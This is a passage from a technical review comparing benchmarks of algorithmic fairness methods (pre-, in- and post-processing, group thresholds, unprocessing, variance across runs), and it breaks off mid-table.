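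HSIC had the best trade-off overall, doing especially well on tabular data and less well on photographs. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and raising its strength did not reliably make it fairer, whereas raising the strength of the other methods usually did. On both kinds of data, fairness fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, so a ranking may depend on when training stops. Other researchers have since rerun FFB with different settings.

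Dividing by the unmodified network's gap makes sense only if there is a gap to begin with. Han and colleagues checked this for each dataset, and some of their results were:

| Dataset and groups | Gap in positive rates, in points |
|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| German credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, sex | 2.1 ± 0.6 |
| KDD Census, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
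| ACSMobility, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

They judge the last four datasets unsuitable for testing fairness methods. The German credit data have a larger gap, but only 1,000 records, and the gap varies widely between splits. In ACSMobility, where the task is to predict who has moved house, the unmodified network probably gives nearly everyone a positive prediction, since about 77% of people have the positive label and the network is right about 77% of the time. That would leave almost no gap between groups for a fairness method to reduce.

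Restricting a benchmark to one stage makes its methods easier to compare. Every method in FFB changes the training of the same kind of network, and none needs to know a person's group at decision time, so a difference in scores is evidence about the penalties themselves. But a lender can't learn from FFB whether any of these penalties is worth retraining a model for, because the benchmark has no pre-processing method or group-specific thresholds to compare them with.

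### How ABCFair sets up its comparison

ABCFair covers all three stages. Defrance and colleagues ran four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and one post-processing method, Error Parity, which sets a separate threshold for each group. They used six datasets, five of them prediction tasks from a large US census survey. The sixth is a small dataset on school performance that has a second, less biased set of labels. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

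This benchmark addresses the comparability problems by reporting many measurements and letting the user choose among them. The code computes seven statistics for each model, on both soft scores and hard decisions, with three ways of forming groups. The binary format has one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The parallel format compares groups by sex, age and race separately and keeps the worst violation. The intersectional format treats each combination, such as older Black women, as a separate group.

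The user then sets a maximum fairness violation, and the method that performs best within that limit ranks first. By default, the software uses limits of 25%, 50% and 100% of the unmodified model's violation (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024, *Supplementary material*). The possible choices produce 98 tables if the less biased labels are counted as a seventh dataset.

Two details of the set-up affect the rankings. The researchers chose the network's size and learning rate to suit the unmodified model and kept them for every fairness method, although a method might work better with other values. They also tried each method at five strengths. For the census task, which the paper reports in full, they added more strengths by hand to fill gaps in the tables, six for Label Flipping but only two for Prevalence Sampling. The winning entry is the best one within the limit, so a method with more settings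 has more chances to place well.

### Group format and output type

The fully reported task is ACSPublicCoverage, in which a model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. The violation of the unmodified model depends heavily on how the benchmark forms the groups:

| Definition | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, soft scores (mean-score parity) | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
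| Equal opportunity, soft scores | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Demographic parity, hard decisions | 0.11 | 0.50 | – |

For mean-score parity, the violation is ten times as large in the intersectional format as in the binary one. Part of the difference is arithmetic. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for subgroups of women, so at least one subgroup must be at least as far from the overall rate as all women are. The intersectional violation therefore can't be smaller than the parallel one.

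The preprint's caption departs from this rule for the table's empty cell, giving 0.31. This is almost certainly a mistake. If the unmodified model had a violation of 0.31, most methods would easily stay within 0.50 at their gentlest setting, but eight of the ten have no entry at that limit. The equal opportunity caption gives the same number, so it may be a copying error.

In these figures, ACSPublicCoverage has little disparity to remove with two groups, as Han and colleagues found in FFB, but plenty with finer groups. Whether a dataset is suitable therefore depends on the groups a benchmark compares.

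The type of output changes the ranking even more. For soft scores, ABCFair measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The unmodified model reaches 81.2%, as does KL-projection, one of the two fairret penalties, at every limit and for every group format. Error Parity reaches only about 69.5% with binary groups, but on hard decisions it matches the unmodified model's accuracy of 78.8%.

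Defrance and colleagues explain that Error Parity was not designed for soft scores. It outputs a 0 or a 1, and for such outputs AUROC reduces to

(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

For example, this is (1 + 0.76 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.76 for the lender's original decisions, however well the underlying scores ranked the applicants. Rounding any model's scores to 0 and 1 would lower its AUROC. The drop of about 12 points therefore comes mostly from discarding the scores, and is weak evidence of how much fairness reduces performance.

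The reverse happens on hard decisions. These are the best accuracies within each limit on demographic parity, in the parallel format:

| Permitted violation | Error Parity | Exponentiated Gradient | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 49.6% | none within the limit |
| 0.30 | 78.3% | 72.3% | none within the limit |
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.6% to 78.9% for seven of them |

The unmodified model's own violation is 0.50, so a method can meet the limit of 0.50 without reducing the violation. The KL-projection penalty, which equalises only average scores, ranks first on soft scores but fails both stricter limits. An agency that shows scores to a caseworker should therefore expect to choose a different method from the same benchmark than one that automates its decisions.

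Output type doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Exponentiated Gradient is also meant for hard decisions, but even at the loosest limit its accuracy is more than six points below the unmodified model's.

### Pre-processing and untargeted definitions

Defrance and colleagues found that very low violations were hard to reach with pre-processing methods, even at high strengths. Learning Fair Representations reached them for the finer group formats, but its AUROC fell to 63.0%. This fits the argument that parity in the data can be lost before the final decision.

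The evidence about the stage itself is weaker than it looks, though. Two of the four pre-processing methods, Label Flipping and Prevalence Sampling, have no target fairness definition, and Learning Fair Representations accepts only two groups. Only the two fairret penalties can target parallel groups, and both are in-processing methods. A pre-processing method with the same options might do better, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

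Prejudice Remover and LAFTR have no setting for equal opportunity in ABCFair, yet both reached what the researchers call efficient trade-offs on that definition. This weakens the worry that configurable methods have an unfair advantage. The researchers suggest that the two methods address bias at a "deeper" level.

This comparison shows little with binary groups, because the unmodified model's violation of 0.021 already almost meets the loosest limit of 0.02. The parallel format is a harder test, in which Prejudice Remover reached an AUROC of 79.2% and LAFTR 70.7%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The two fairret penalties, which did target equal opportunity, reached 81.0% and 81.2%. The lack of a setting for equal opportunity therefore seems to have lowered Prejudice Remover's AUROC by about two points, while LAFTR's was around ten points lower than the penalties'.

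Error Parity and Exponentiated Gradient can also target equal opportunity, and they scored about 69%. Prejudice Remover beat both, even though it doesn't target equal opportunity, because the benchmark scored soft outputs. In this comparison, a mismatch in output type hurt results more than a mismatch in definition.

The "deeper" bias explanation is still a guess. LAFTR is a poor example of it, because its equalized-odds setting already includes equal opportunity. Prejudice Remover avoids this problem, but the Adult experiment described earlier suggests that this kind of benefit may disappear under a stricter setting.

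### Scoring the data before training

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a benchmark for pre-processing methods only. FairPrep scores each dataset before and after pre-processing, then trains a model on each version and scores its predictions at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. The threshold sweep reveals models that are fair only at the default of 0.5.

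The first of these steps illustrates how much a score depends on where the benchmark takes it. On Adult, women in the original data are 0.36 times as likely as men to have the positive label. After treatment, the ratios were:

| Method | What it changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | record weights | 1.00 |
| Optimised Pre-processing | features and labels | 0.82 |
| Learning Fair Representations | features and labels | 0.60 |
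| Disparate Impact Remover | features | 0.36 |

Reweighing gets a perfect score by construction. Disparate Impact Remover cannot improve the score, because it edits features to have similar distributions in both groups but doesn't change the labels that the ratio measures. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from its unchanged scores that this kind of editing is "insufficient for correcting entrenched disparities". But six of their seven dataset measures depend only on labels, weights and group membership, so those six could not have detected any benefit. The relevant test is whether a model trained on the edited features makes fairer predictions.

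The paper reports prediction results only for reweighing, on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. With reweighing, most fairness measures stayed closer to parity across the thresholds than without it, and balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) stayed about the same. This supports reweighing over no treatment but doesn't rank the four methods.

The dataset measures did uncover one failure. Learning Fair Representations turned all 1,000 people in the German credit data into good risks, which gives perfect parity and a useless dataset. On Adult it cut the number of positive labels from 11,687 to 4,664, and on COMPAS from 2,795 to 161. (Oldfield and colleagues write that it often removed all positive labels on those two datasets, but their own table has these counts.)

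### Whether a ranking carries over to other data

Most benchmarks reuse a few datasets, especially Adult, COMPAS and German credit. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets. Combining each dataset with its available sensitive attributes gives 136 scenarios. They ran seven methods from all three stages and an unmodified logistic regression on every scenario with five random seeds, which produced 5,440 models.

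No method was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations, adversarial debiasing and Grid Search Reduction (a relative of Exponentiated Gradient) tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably. In many cases a method's score differed from the baseline's by 0.01 or less, so the method had practically no effect.

Simson and colleagues then trained further models to predict each method's effect on equalized odds from properties of the dataset. Overall, the most influential property was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. These findings give practitioners a reason to look for benchmark results on datasets that resemble their own, which is more useful than an average rank.

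Some of the instability may come from the benchmark's design. Its 5,440 runs cover 136 scenarios, eight models and five seeds, so each method is tested at only one setting. A method with a high default strength may then look fairer and less accurate than one with a low default, even if their Pareto frontiers are identical. The benchmark also scores every method on equalized odds and demographic parity, regardless of which fairness definition the method targets.

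The corpus includes smaller collections of scenarios for researchers who can't run everything. An algorithm builds them by adding one scenario at a time, choosing the one where the methods' effects correlate least with their effects in the scenarios already chosen. This is meant to add variety, which should make it harder for a method to win by suiting one type of dataset. However, random noise also lowers correlations, so the algorithm may pick scenarios where the methods have almost no effect and their ranking is close to random.

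*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, July 2026) tests whether the order of the stages holds on synthetic data. An organisation that can't share personal records can release synthetic ones with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record affects the probability of each possible release. A parameter ε sets the limit. At ε = 0.05, one person's record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.05, and larger values of ε give weaker protection. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on such data at twelve values of ε, with eight fairness methods, four datasets and 20 random seeds, and tested them on real records.

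Adding a fairness method reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 0.12 on average and the gap in positive rates by 0.09, compared with using private synthetic data alone. The accuracy gap grew by 0.02 on average and shrank in only 40% of the comparisons. Someone who measured only the accuracy gap would conclude that these methods make fairness slightly worse.

To compare stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combine performance U (accuracy or F1 score) and the fairness gap m into a distance from a perfect model:

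√(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²)

By this score, post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of paired comparisons and in-processing in 79.2%. The average advantages were 0.020 and 0.029.

Ranking models by the formula can lead to a different choice than setting a maximum permitted gap. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.158, while one with 85% accuracy and a gap of 0.15 scores 0.150, and lower scores are better. A benchmark that permits a gap of up to 0.10 would accept only the first model. The comparison also covers only gaps in positive rates and true positive rates. It represents each stage by whichever of its methods did best in each run, which a user could know only after seeing the results.

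Post-processing seemed to have an advantage because it tuned its adjustments on real records, while the other methods used only synthetic ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the tests with private synthetic records for tuning and reached the same overall conclusion, which is good evidence that their result does not depend on access to real data. Their explanation is that privacy noise distorts the training data, but a threshold adjustment can still use whatever useful information remains in the scores. The two successful post-processing methods need each person's group at decision time, a requirement that the distance formula doesn't include.

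### Prompts as fairness methods

Language models can make the same kinds of decision from a written description of a person. The usual way to make them fairer is to choose which examples go in the prompt, for instance half from each sex and half with each outcome. This method fits none of the three stages. It selects data, as pre-processing does, but the model isn't trained on that data, and the method neither changes the model nor adjusts its outputs afterwards.

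*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prompt-based methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks. The prompt-based methods used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 16 examples in each prompt. Averaged over the tasks, the conventional methods had 48% smaller gaps in positive rates, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms.

These averages compare two different base models as well as two kinds of method. The table gives the gap in positive rates without any fairness method and then the average over the eight methods:

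| Task | Conventional models | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 → 0.108 | 0.262 → 0.154 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 → 0.060 | 0.213 → 0.106 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 → 0.127 | 0.236 → 0.131 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 → 0.116 | 0.608 → 0.389 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.021 → 0.012 | 0.087 → 0.037 |
| Credit default, age | 0.053 → 0.035 | 0.018 → 0.068 |

On Adult with sex as the attribute, both kinds of method removed about 40% of the gap. The prompted model ended up less fair because it started out less fair. Prompting removed the larger share for race on Adult and sex in the credit data, and the conventional methods did on the other three tasks. Excluding COMPAS with race reduces the average advantage of the conventional methods from 48% to about 31%.

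The starting point doesn't matter to a lender who just wants the fairest accurate system, and the conventional methods are the better choice in this study. The result is much less clear for a researcher who wants to know whether choosing examples is a good way to reduce bias.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Adult with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the study doesn't show how the newer models would perform.

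Earlier papers had reported better results for prompting, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to the test data. Those papers used test sets with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a balanced test set to a random sample of Adult, the average gap in positive rates between the sexes rose from 0.074 to 0.162, while the gap in true positive rates hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

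The identity from the section on definitions explains why. A balanced test set gives both groups a base rate of one half, so the term for differing base rates disappears and the gap in positive rates becomes

½ × gap in true positive rates + ½ × gap in false positive rates

This is the signed mean that AIF360 calls the average odds difference, and the results confirm it. Without any fairness method, the gap in positive rates between the sexes on the balanced set and the average odds difference were both 0.143. The earlier papers had in effect measured a version of equalized odds and called it demographic parity.

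For race, the gap in true positive rates also rose, from 0.090 to 0.172. Chance may be part of the reason, because both test sets had just 512 people. By the proportions Han and colleagues give for Adult, a random sample of that size would include only about 50 people from the smaller racial group, few of them with high incomes.

Prompting also uses very little of the available data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the full training set, fairness and accuracy both improved over prompting. The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the conventional methods in 61% of the fairness comparisons, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Three of the four fine-tuning strategies first applied an ordinary pre-processing method to the data, so they again fit within the usual stages.

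### When there is no fixed test set

A model that writes text or draws pictures has no list of correct labels, so an evaluator must also decide what to ask it and what counts as a biased answer. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that these choices make most fairness results for generative models impossible to compare. To show this, they used a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to produce 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often stereotype keywords appeared for each combination of religion and gender, and took the highest of the four rates.

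The rate was 23% when the prompt asked for a continuation of a story, 13% for notes on a workplace incident, 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, and 4% for a memo from a human resources department. An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would pass the model on memos but fail it on stories. Changing only the random seed moved the rate between 9.4% and 12.5%, so the type of prompt affected the rate far more than the seed did.

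However, the experiment measures the level of stereotyping and is less informative about differences between groups. In the stories, all four groups exceeded the 5% limit, so the failing result doesn't mean that the model treated one group worse than another. Because the experiment tested only one model, it also can't establish whether the choice of prompt would change which of two models ranks higher, as a benchmark must.

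Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every fairness claim about a generative model come with a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, groups, sampling settings, scoring rules and treatment of refusals. A reader could then see that one audit used stories and another used memos, but could not convert one result into the other. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still choose prompts that make their model look fair.

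## Experiments that equalise base models, tuning and permitted violation

A shared pipeline such as FFB's gives every method the same data, network and training settings. This removes differences in data preparation, but a setting may still suit one method better than another. HSIC, for example, estimates how strongly predictions depend on group membership by comparing pairs of people within each training batch. A batch of 1,024 people contains 523,776 pairs, compared with 496 in a batch of 32, so fixing a large batch size for every method gives HSIC a much better estimate to train on. One method may also start from a weaker base model than another, or have to meet a stricter limit on its fairness violation.

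### Two errors in comparisons with group thresholds

Since 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on the group-specific thresholds of Hardt, Price and Srebro. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors made the thresholds look worse than they are. (Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers.)

One error is to compare fairness methods that use different base models. If a researcher applies a new method to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and compares it with thresholds applied to a less accurate logistic regression, the new method may perform better only because of its base model.

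The other error is to compare methods at different permitted violations. Researchers usually set thresholds for exact equality, because the standard algorithm and popular software do this, while most other methods only narrow the gap. Closing the last part of a gap can lower accuracy considerably. In Cruz and Hardt's 2024 talk on the paper, an example model has an accuracy of 80.1% with no fairness limit, 79.9% with a permitted violation of 0.05 and 77.6% with exact equality. Thresholds with a permitted violation of 0.05 would therefore beat a rival method that has 79% accuracy at the same violation, but the rival would look more accurate if it were compared with thresholds set for exact equality.

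Exact equalized odds reduces accuracy so much because every group must have the same true positive and false positive rates. Suppose a model is better at recognising good borrowers among men. At a false positive rate of 0.2, it can reach a true positive rate of 0.8 for men but only 0.7 for women. To equalise the groups at that false positive rate, the lender has to lower the men's true positive rate to 0.7, which means deciding some men's applications at random. If the true positive rates may differ by 0.05, the men's rate only has to fall to 0.75.

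Cruz and Hardt wrote software, which *ABCFair* calls Error Parity, to find the best thresholds for any permitted violation. For each group, the software starts with all the pairs of true and false positive rates that can be achieved by applying thresholds to the scores, including random mixtures of thresholds. It then picks one pair per group to minimise total errors while keeping the differences between groups in both rates within the permitted limit. This is a linear program, which standard solvers can usually solve in seconds.

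### How unprocessing works

Two finished models may still have different base models, and a model trained with a fairness penalty has no separate base model to inspect. Unprocessing approximates one by choosing the threshold for each group that minimises errors, with no limit on unfairness.

In both groups of the opening example, method B approves 75% of the people who repaid and 25% of those who defaulted, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. The lender's original classifier is more accurate but has a violation of 0.10, measured as the larger of the two gaps, so neither dominates the other.

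Suppose method B gave nine women scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and four of them repaid and five defaulted. To unprocess B, the lender raises the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Refusing these nine women corrects five mistakes and makes four new ones, so accuracy rises to 75.5%. The women's true positive rate falls to 0.65, which brings the violation to 0.10. Unprocessing leaves the original classifier unchanged if 0.5 is already its best threshold for both groups.

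| | Accuracy | Violation of equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76% | 0.10 |
| Method B | 75% | 0 |
| Method B, unprocessed | 75.5% | 0.10 |
| Original classifier, new group thresholds | 75.5% | 0.017 |

At the same violation of 0.10, the original classifier is half a percentage point more accurate, so its scores are probably better to work with. In the last row, the lender tests this by raising the men's threshold and lowering the women's. The first change refuses two more men who repaid and two who defaulted, and the second approves two more women who repaid and three who defaulted. If method B used the same allowance of 0.017 by refusing one in six of the nine women, its accuracy would be only about 75.1%.

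Unprocessing usually changes ordinary models little. Cruz and Hardt explain that ordinary training tends to produce scores that are accurate probabilities within each group. Approving someone with a score of r is then a mistake with probability 1 − r, and refusing them is a mistake with probability r, so approval is more likely to be correct whenever r is above 0.5, whatever the person's group.

Unprocessing can undo a shift in one group's scores, but not a change in the order of people within a group. If a fairness method has ranked some women who default above women who repay, no threshold can accept the women who repay and reject those who default, and the unprocessed model will be less accurate than one trained without a fairness method.

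### Group thresholds against 1,000 models at a time

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. They trained gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and with five fairness methods. Learning Fair Representations and Correlation Remover change the data, while Exponentiated Gradient, Grid Search and FairGBM change the training. They tried 50 randomly chosen settings for each of the 20 compatible combinations. They ran all five tasks with four racial groups and again with two, and added a medical survey, MEPS, giving 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

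In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then set group thresholds on that model's scores for permitted violations spaced 0.01 apart. On separate test data, these thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of violation in all 11 scenarios, within 95% confidence intervals.

The most accurate model always used gradient boosting. In three of the five tasks with four groups, a fairness method produced it (Correlation Remover twice and Grid Search once). Some fairness methods can therefore improve the predicted scores, but a user can unprocess the resulting model and set thresholds on it. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain part of the improvement. Exponentiated Gradient, for instance, took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

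Half of the 16 pairings with a fairness method used Learning Fair Representations or Correlation Remover. Neither targets equalized odds, the fairness definition used for scoring, so their poor results are weak evidence that thresholds work better. The three in-processing methods are a better test because they can target equalized odds. Exponentiated Gradient and FairGBM did best among the rivals.

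The scenarios with two groups are also less demanding. In four of the five census tasks, the most accurate model already had a violation below 0.1, and in ACSMobility and ACSEmployment the violation was below 0.01. Han and colleagues had judged the same two tasks unsuitable in FFB, where they used sex instead of race as the sensitive attribute.

### Why good scores can be enough

Hardt and colleagues had already proved a theorem that makes this result plausible. Their proof uses R*, the true probability that a person repays, given their features and group. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds can be replaced by one that gives each applicant the decision the original gives a random person with the same group and the same R*. This swap leaves accuracy and both error rates unchanged on average, because R* already contains everything the features reveal about repayment. The new decisions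 depend only on R* and the group, so no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can be more accurate than the best equalized-odds rule that uses only those two inputs.

A real model's scores R only approximate R*. Hardt and colleagues show that the best rule based on R and the group satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

For people with the same group and label, we can compare the share with R above a threshold to the share with R* above it. The largest such difference, over all groups, labels and thresholds, is d. If d is 0.01, the rule's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier. Many benchmarks rank methods on smaller differences, so the theorem can't be used to predict which method will come first.

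The argument extends beyond equalized odds. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) gives a similar bound for parity in outputs, where the extra error depends on the average distance between the model's scores and the best possible scores. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) presents one method for each stage, all designed to reach the same optimal classifier. In theory, then, no stage has to be less accurate than the others.

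### When thresholds fail

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which correcting a finished model does no better than chance. Suppose half the applicants repay. Group 1 contains 90% of the people who repay and 10% of those who default. Everyone else is in group 0. A feature X equals 1 for 80% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default, whatever their group.

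A model trained only for accuracy ignores X, approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0. It is 90% accurate and as unfair as possible. A correction that uses only the model's decisions and the group can't distinguish between applicants in the same group. To equalise the error rates, it has to approve the same share of each group at random, which gives 50% accuracy. Deciding by X alone would satisfy equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

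This failure occurs because the model outputs decisions instead of scores. In group 1, the true probability of repayment is 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for the others. In group 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 therefore approves exactly the people with X = 1. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) likewise finds that post-processing the best possible scores gives the best fair classifier, but post-processing hard decisions may not.

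Woodworth and colleagues also give an example in which the model does output scores. If a linear model can use only one feature, training selects group membership, because that is the best single predictor. The scores then contain no information about X, so no threshold can recover it.

Cruz and Hardt respond that such cases didn't arise in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on tables of this kind. They are less sure about small datasets such as MEPS (49,075 people), where their results had wide confidence intervals. They didn't test images or text, where the most accurate model may be further from the optimum.

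The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* makes the broader claim that setting group-specific thresholds "works best". The paper's experiments support this for hard decisions and equalized odds on tabular data, but they don't cover soft scores. In *ABCFair*, Error Parity ranked far behind on soft scores but did well on hard decisions under demographic parity.

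The claim also doesn't help a lender that can't use the sensitive attribute when making decisions. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists post-processing methods, and the first nine, published between 2010 and 2020, all need the attribute at decision time. A 2024 method by Xian and Zhao has a version that doesn't. Exponentiated Gradient needs the attribute only in training, so it may be the better choice for such a lender even if thresholds would be more accurate.

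Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found post-processing strongest in their tests on private synthetic data, but results differed widely between post-processing methods. Reject Option Classification, which changes decisions only for people near the threshold, reduced the gaps most consistently. Calibrated Equalized Odds had the most variable results, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi advise against it as a default.

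### Tuning each method separately

FFB had ranked HSIC first among in-processing methods. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran FFB's code on seven tabular datasets, with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture for each. On the Adult data, for example, they used batches of 128 to 4,096 people, learning rates of 0.001 to 0.1, and networks with one to four hidden layers.

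No method was consistently best. On Adult, HSIC gave the best trade-offs with FFB's own settings, but Prejudice Remover and the penalty for demographic parity did as well or better with some other settings. With the largest batch size and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that usually did best failed to converge, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, which had been unremarkable with other settings, reached good fairness scores.

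HSIC was also weaker on COMPAS and German credit, even with the default settings. Both datasets are small, and their default batch has 32 people. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small number of pairs in each batch. This weakness was not visible in FFB's overall ranking because most of its datasets were large and used large batches.

LAFTR showed the opposite pattern, performing poorly on most datasets but competitively on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the feature encoding is responsible. FFB gives each category of a feature its own column, so an occupation feature with 14 categories becomes 14 columns. LAFTR has to learn a compact representation of all these columns, and COMPAS has the fewest. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't rerun LAFTR with another encoding, and COMPAS's smaller size or different batch size could also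 account for the result.

Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset when compared only by their Pareto frontiers over all settings and random seeds. All seven were competitive on German credit, but that dataset is so small that real differences may be hard to detect. The frontiers also include results from the luckiest seeds, which a user can't count on matching.

A ranking with shared settings and a ranking with tuned settings can both be correct. Suppose two methods reach these accuracies within the same permitted violation:

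| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| Method Q | 75% | 78% | 78% |

A company that already trains with setting 1 and can't change it should choose P, but one that is free to tune has no reason to prefer either method on accuracy. A benchmark with shared settings therefore measures what happens when someone adds a method to an existing pipeline, and its results apply to that pipeline. Tuning each method separately shows which one can produce the best system for a given amount of effort, provided every method gets a similar amount. Cruz and Hardt gave each pairing 50 settings, but Exponentiated Gradient still took far more computing time than plain gradient boosting.

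If tuned methods tie, a user can choose between them on other grounds. Ganesh and colleagues measured training time and "ambiguity", the share of people whose prediction differs among models that are about equally good. These are some of their results for predicting income from the census survey:

| Method | Training time | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 min 10 s | 0.26 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 7 min 10 s | 0.35 |
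| HSIC | 9 min 50 s | 0.38 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 7 min 50 s | 0.49 |
| Prejudice Remover | 10 min | 0.75 |

The demographic parity penalty added no measurable training time here. Prejudice Remover had high ambiguity only on certain datasets, and on ACSMobility its ambiguity was lower than the ordinary network's (0.20 against 0.26).

### Differences between runs

High ambiguity means that a person's outcome may depend on which of several similar models the lender happens to deploy. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this by training 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and giving them all the same test cases. For each person, they calculated "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree:

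1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict 0 and B₁ predict 1. If 100 models split 90 to 10, self-consistency is 0.82. If they split evenly, it is about 0.5, and the person's outcome is close to a coin toss.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had self-consistency below 0.7, and almost a quarter were near 0.5. The groups had nearly identical distributions of self-consistency, so a standard fairness measure would not reveal this inconsistency. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

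This variation can also make a single model look unfair. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If a researcher trains one ordinary model and one with a fairness method, and their gaps are 4 points and 1 point, the difference may be due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues combined the models by majority vote and let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency was below 0.75. Without any fairness method, the remaining gaps in error rates were small or statistically indistinguishable from zero in almost all their tasks, with Adult one of two exceptions. They conclude that most common benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for variance, and that fairness methods are often unnecessary on them.

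The evidence is strong for reporting many runs, but weaker for the claim that the benchmarks are close to fair. The ensembles' results leave out everyone they abstained on, and those people still need a decision. With random forests on COMPAS, this would be almost half the test set. The COMPAS gap of 2.1 points avoids this problem because it is an average over individual models, which never abstain. But it is a gap in error rates, with all non-white defendants combined into one group. Majumder and colleagues found a gap in positive rates of 0.264 on the same dataset, so a method for demographic parity would still have a large gap to reduce.

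### Changing many decisions at once

Design decisions are another source of variation, besides random resampling. In a "multiverse analysis", a researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision and runs every combination. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern did this in *One Model Many Scores* (2023) for the prediction of public health insurance coverage. They produced 61,440 models by varying nine decisions, including the model type, the encoding of age and income, the train-test split, and the cutoff for a positive decision.

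The violation of equalized odds between racial groups spanned the full possible range, from 0 to 1, and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). How the researchers split the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the combination of the two for another 31.3%. The type of model by itself wasn't among the ten most important factors.

Simson and colleagues then scored every model in 28 ways, without changing any predictions. They compared either all racial groups with each other or just the majority with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used either all the test data or a subset such as Los Angeles residents. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest violations were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model had a violation of 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0 under another. They warn that a developer could engage in "fairness hacking"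 by searching for an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair.

Very small groups probably explain much of this range. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, so one or two people can determine its value. The study didn't compare fairness methods. A change in evaluation that raised every method's violation by the same amount would not change their ranking, so these results show that a single score is sensitive to how it is evaluated, but not how often a ranking would change.

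Running every combination takes a lot of compute, but a sample may be enough. Random samples of 1% of the models gave almost the same estimates for the most important decisions as the full set did.

### One threshold method in eight evaluations

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds on eight tasks, from criminal justice to farm lending. The study applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to two or three ordinary models per task. When set to demographic parity, the tool reduced the gap in positive rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap had been below 0.05.

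The five failures among the high-disparity cases all reversed when Narla changed how the study measured the gap or chose the thresholds:

| Data and model | Original test | After the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
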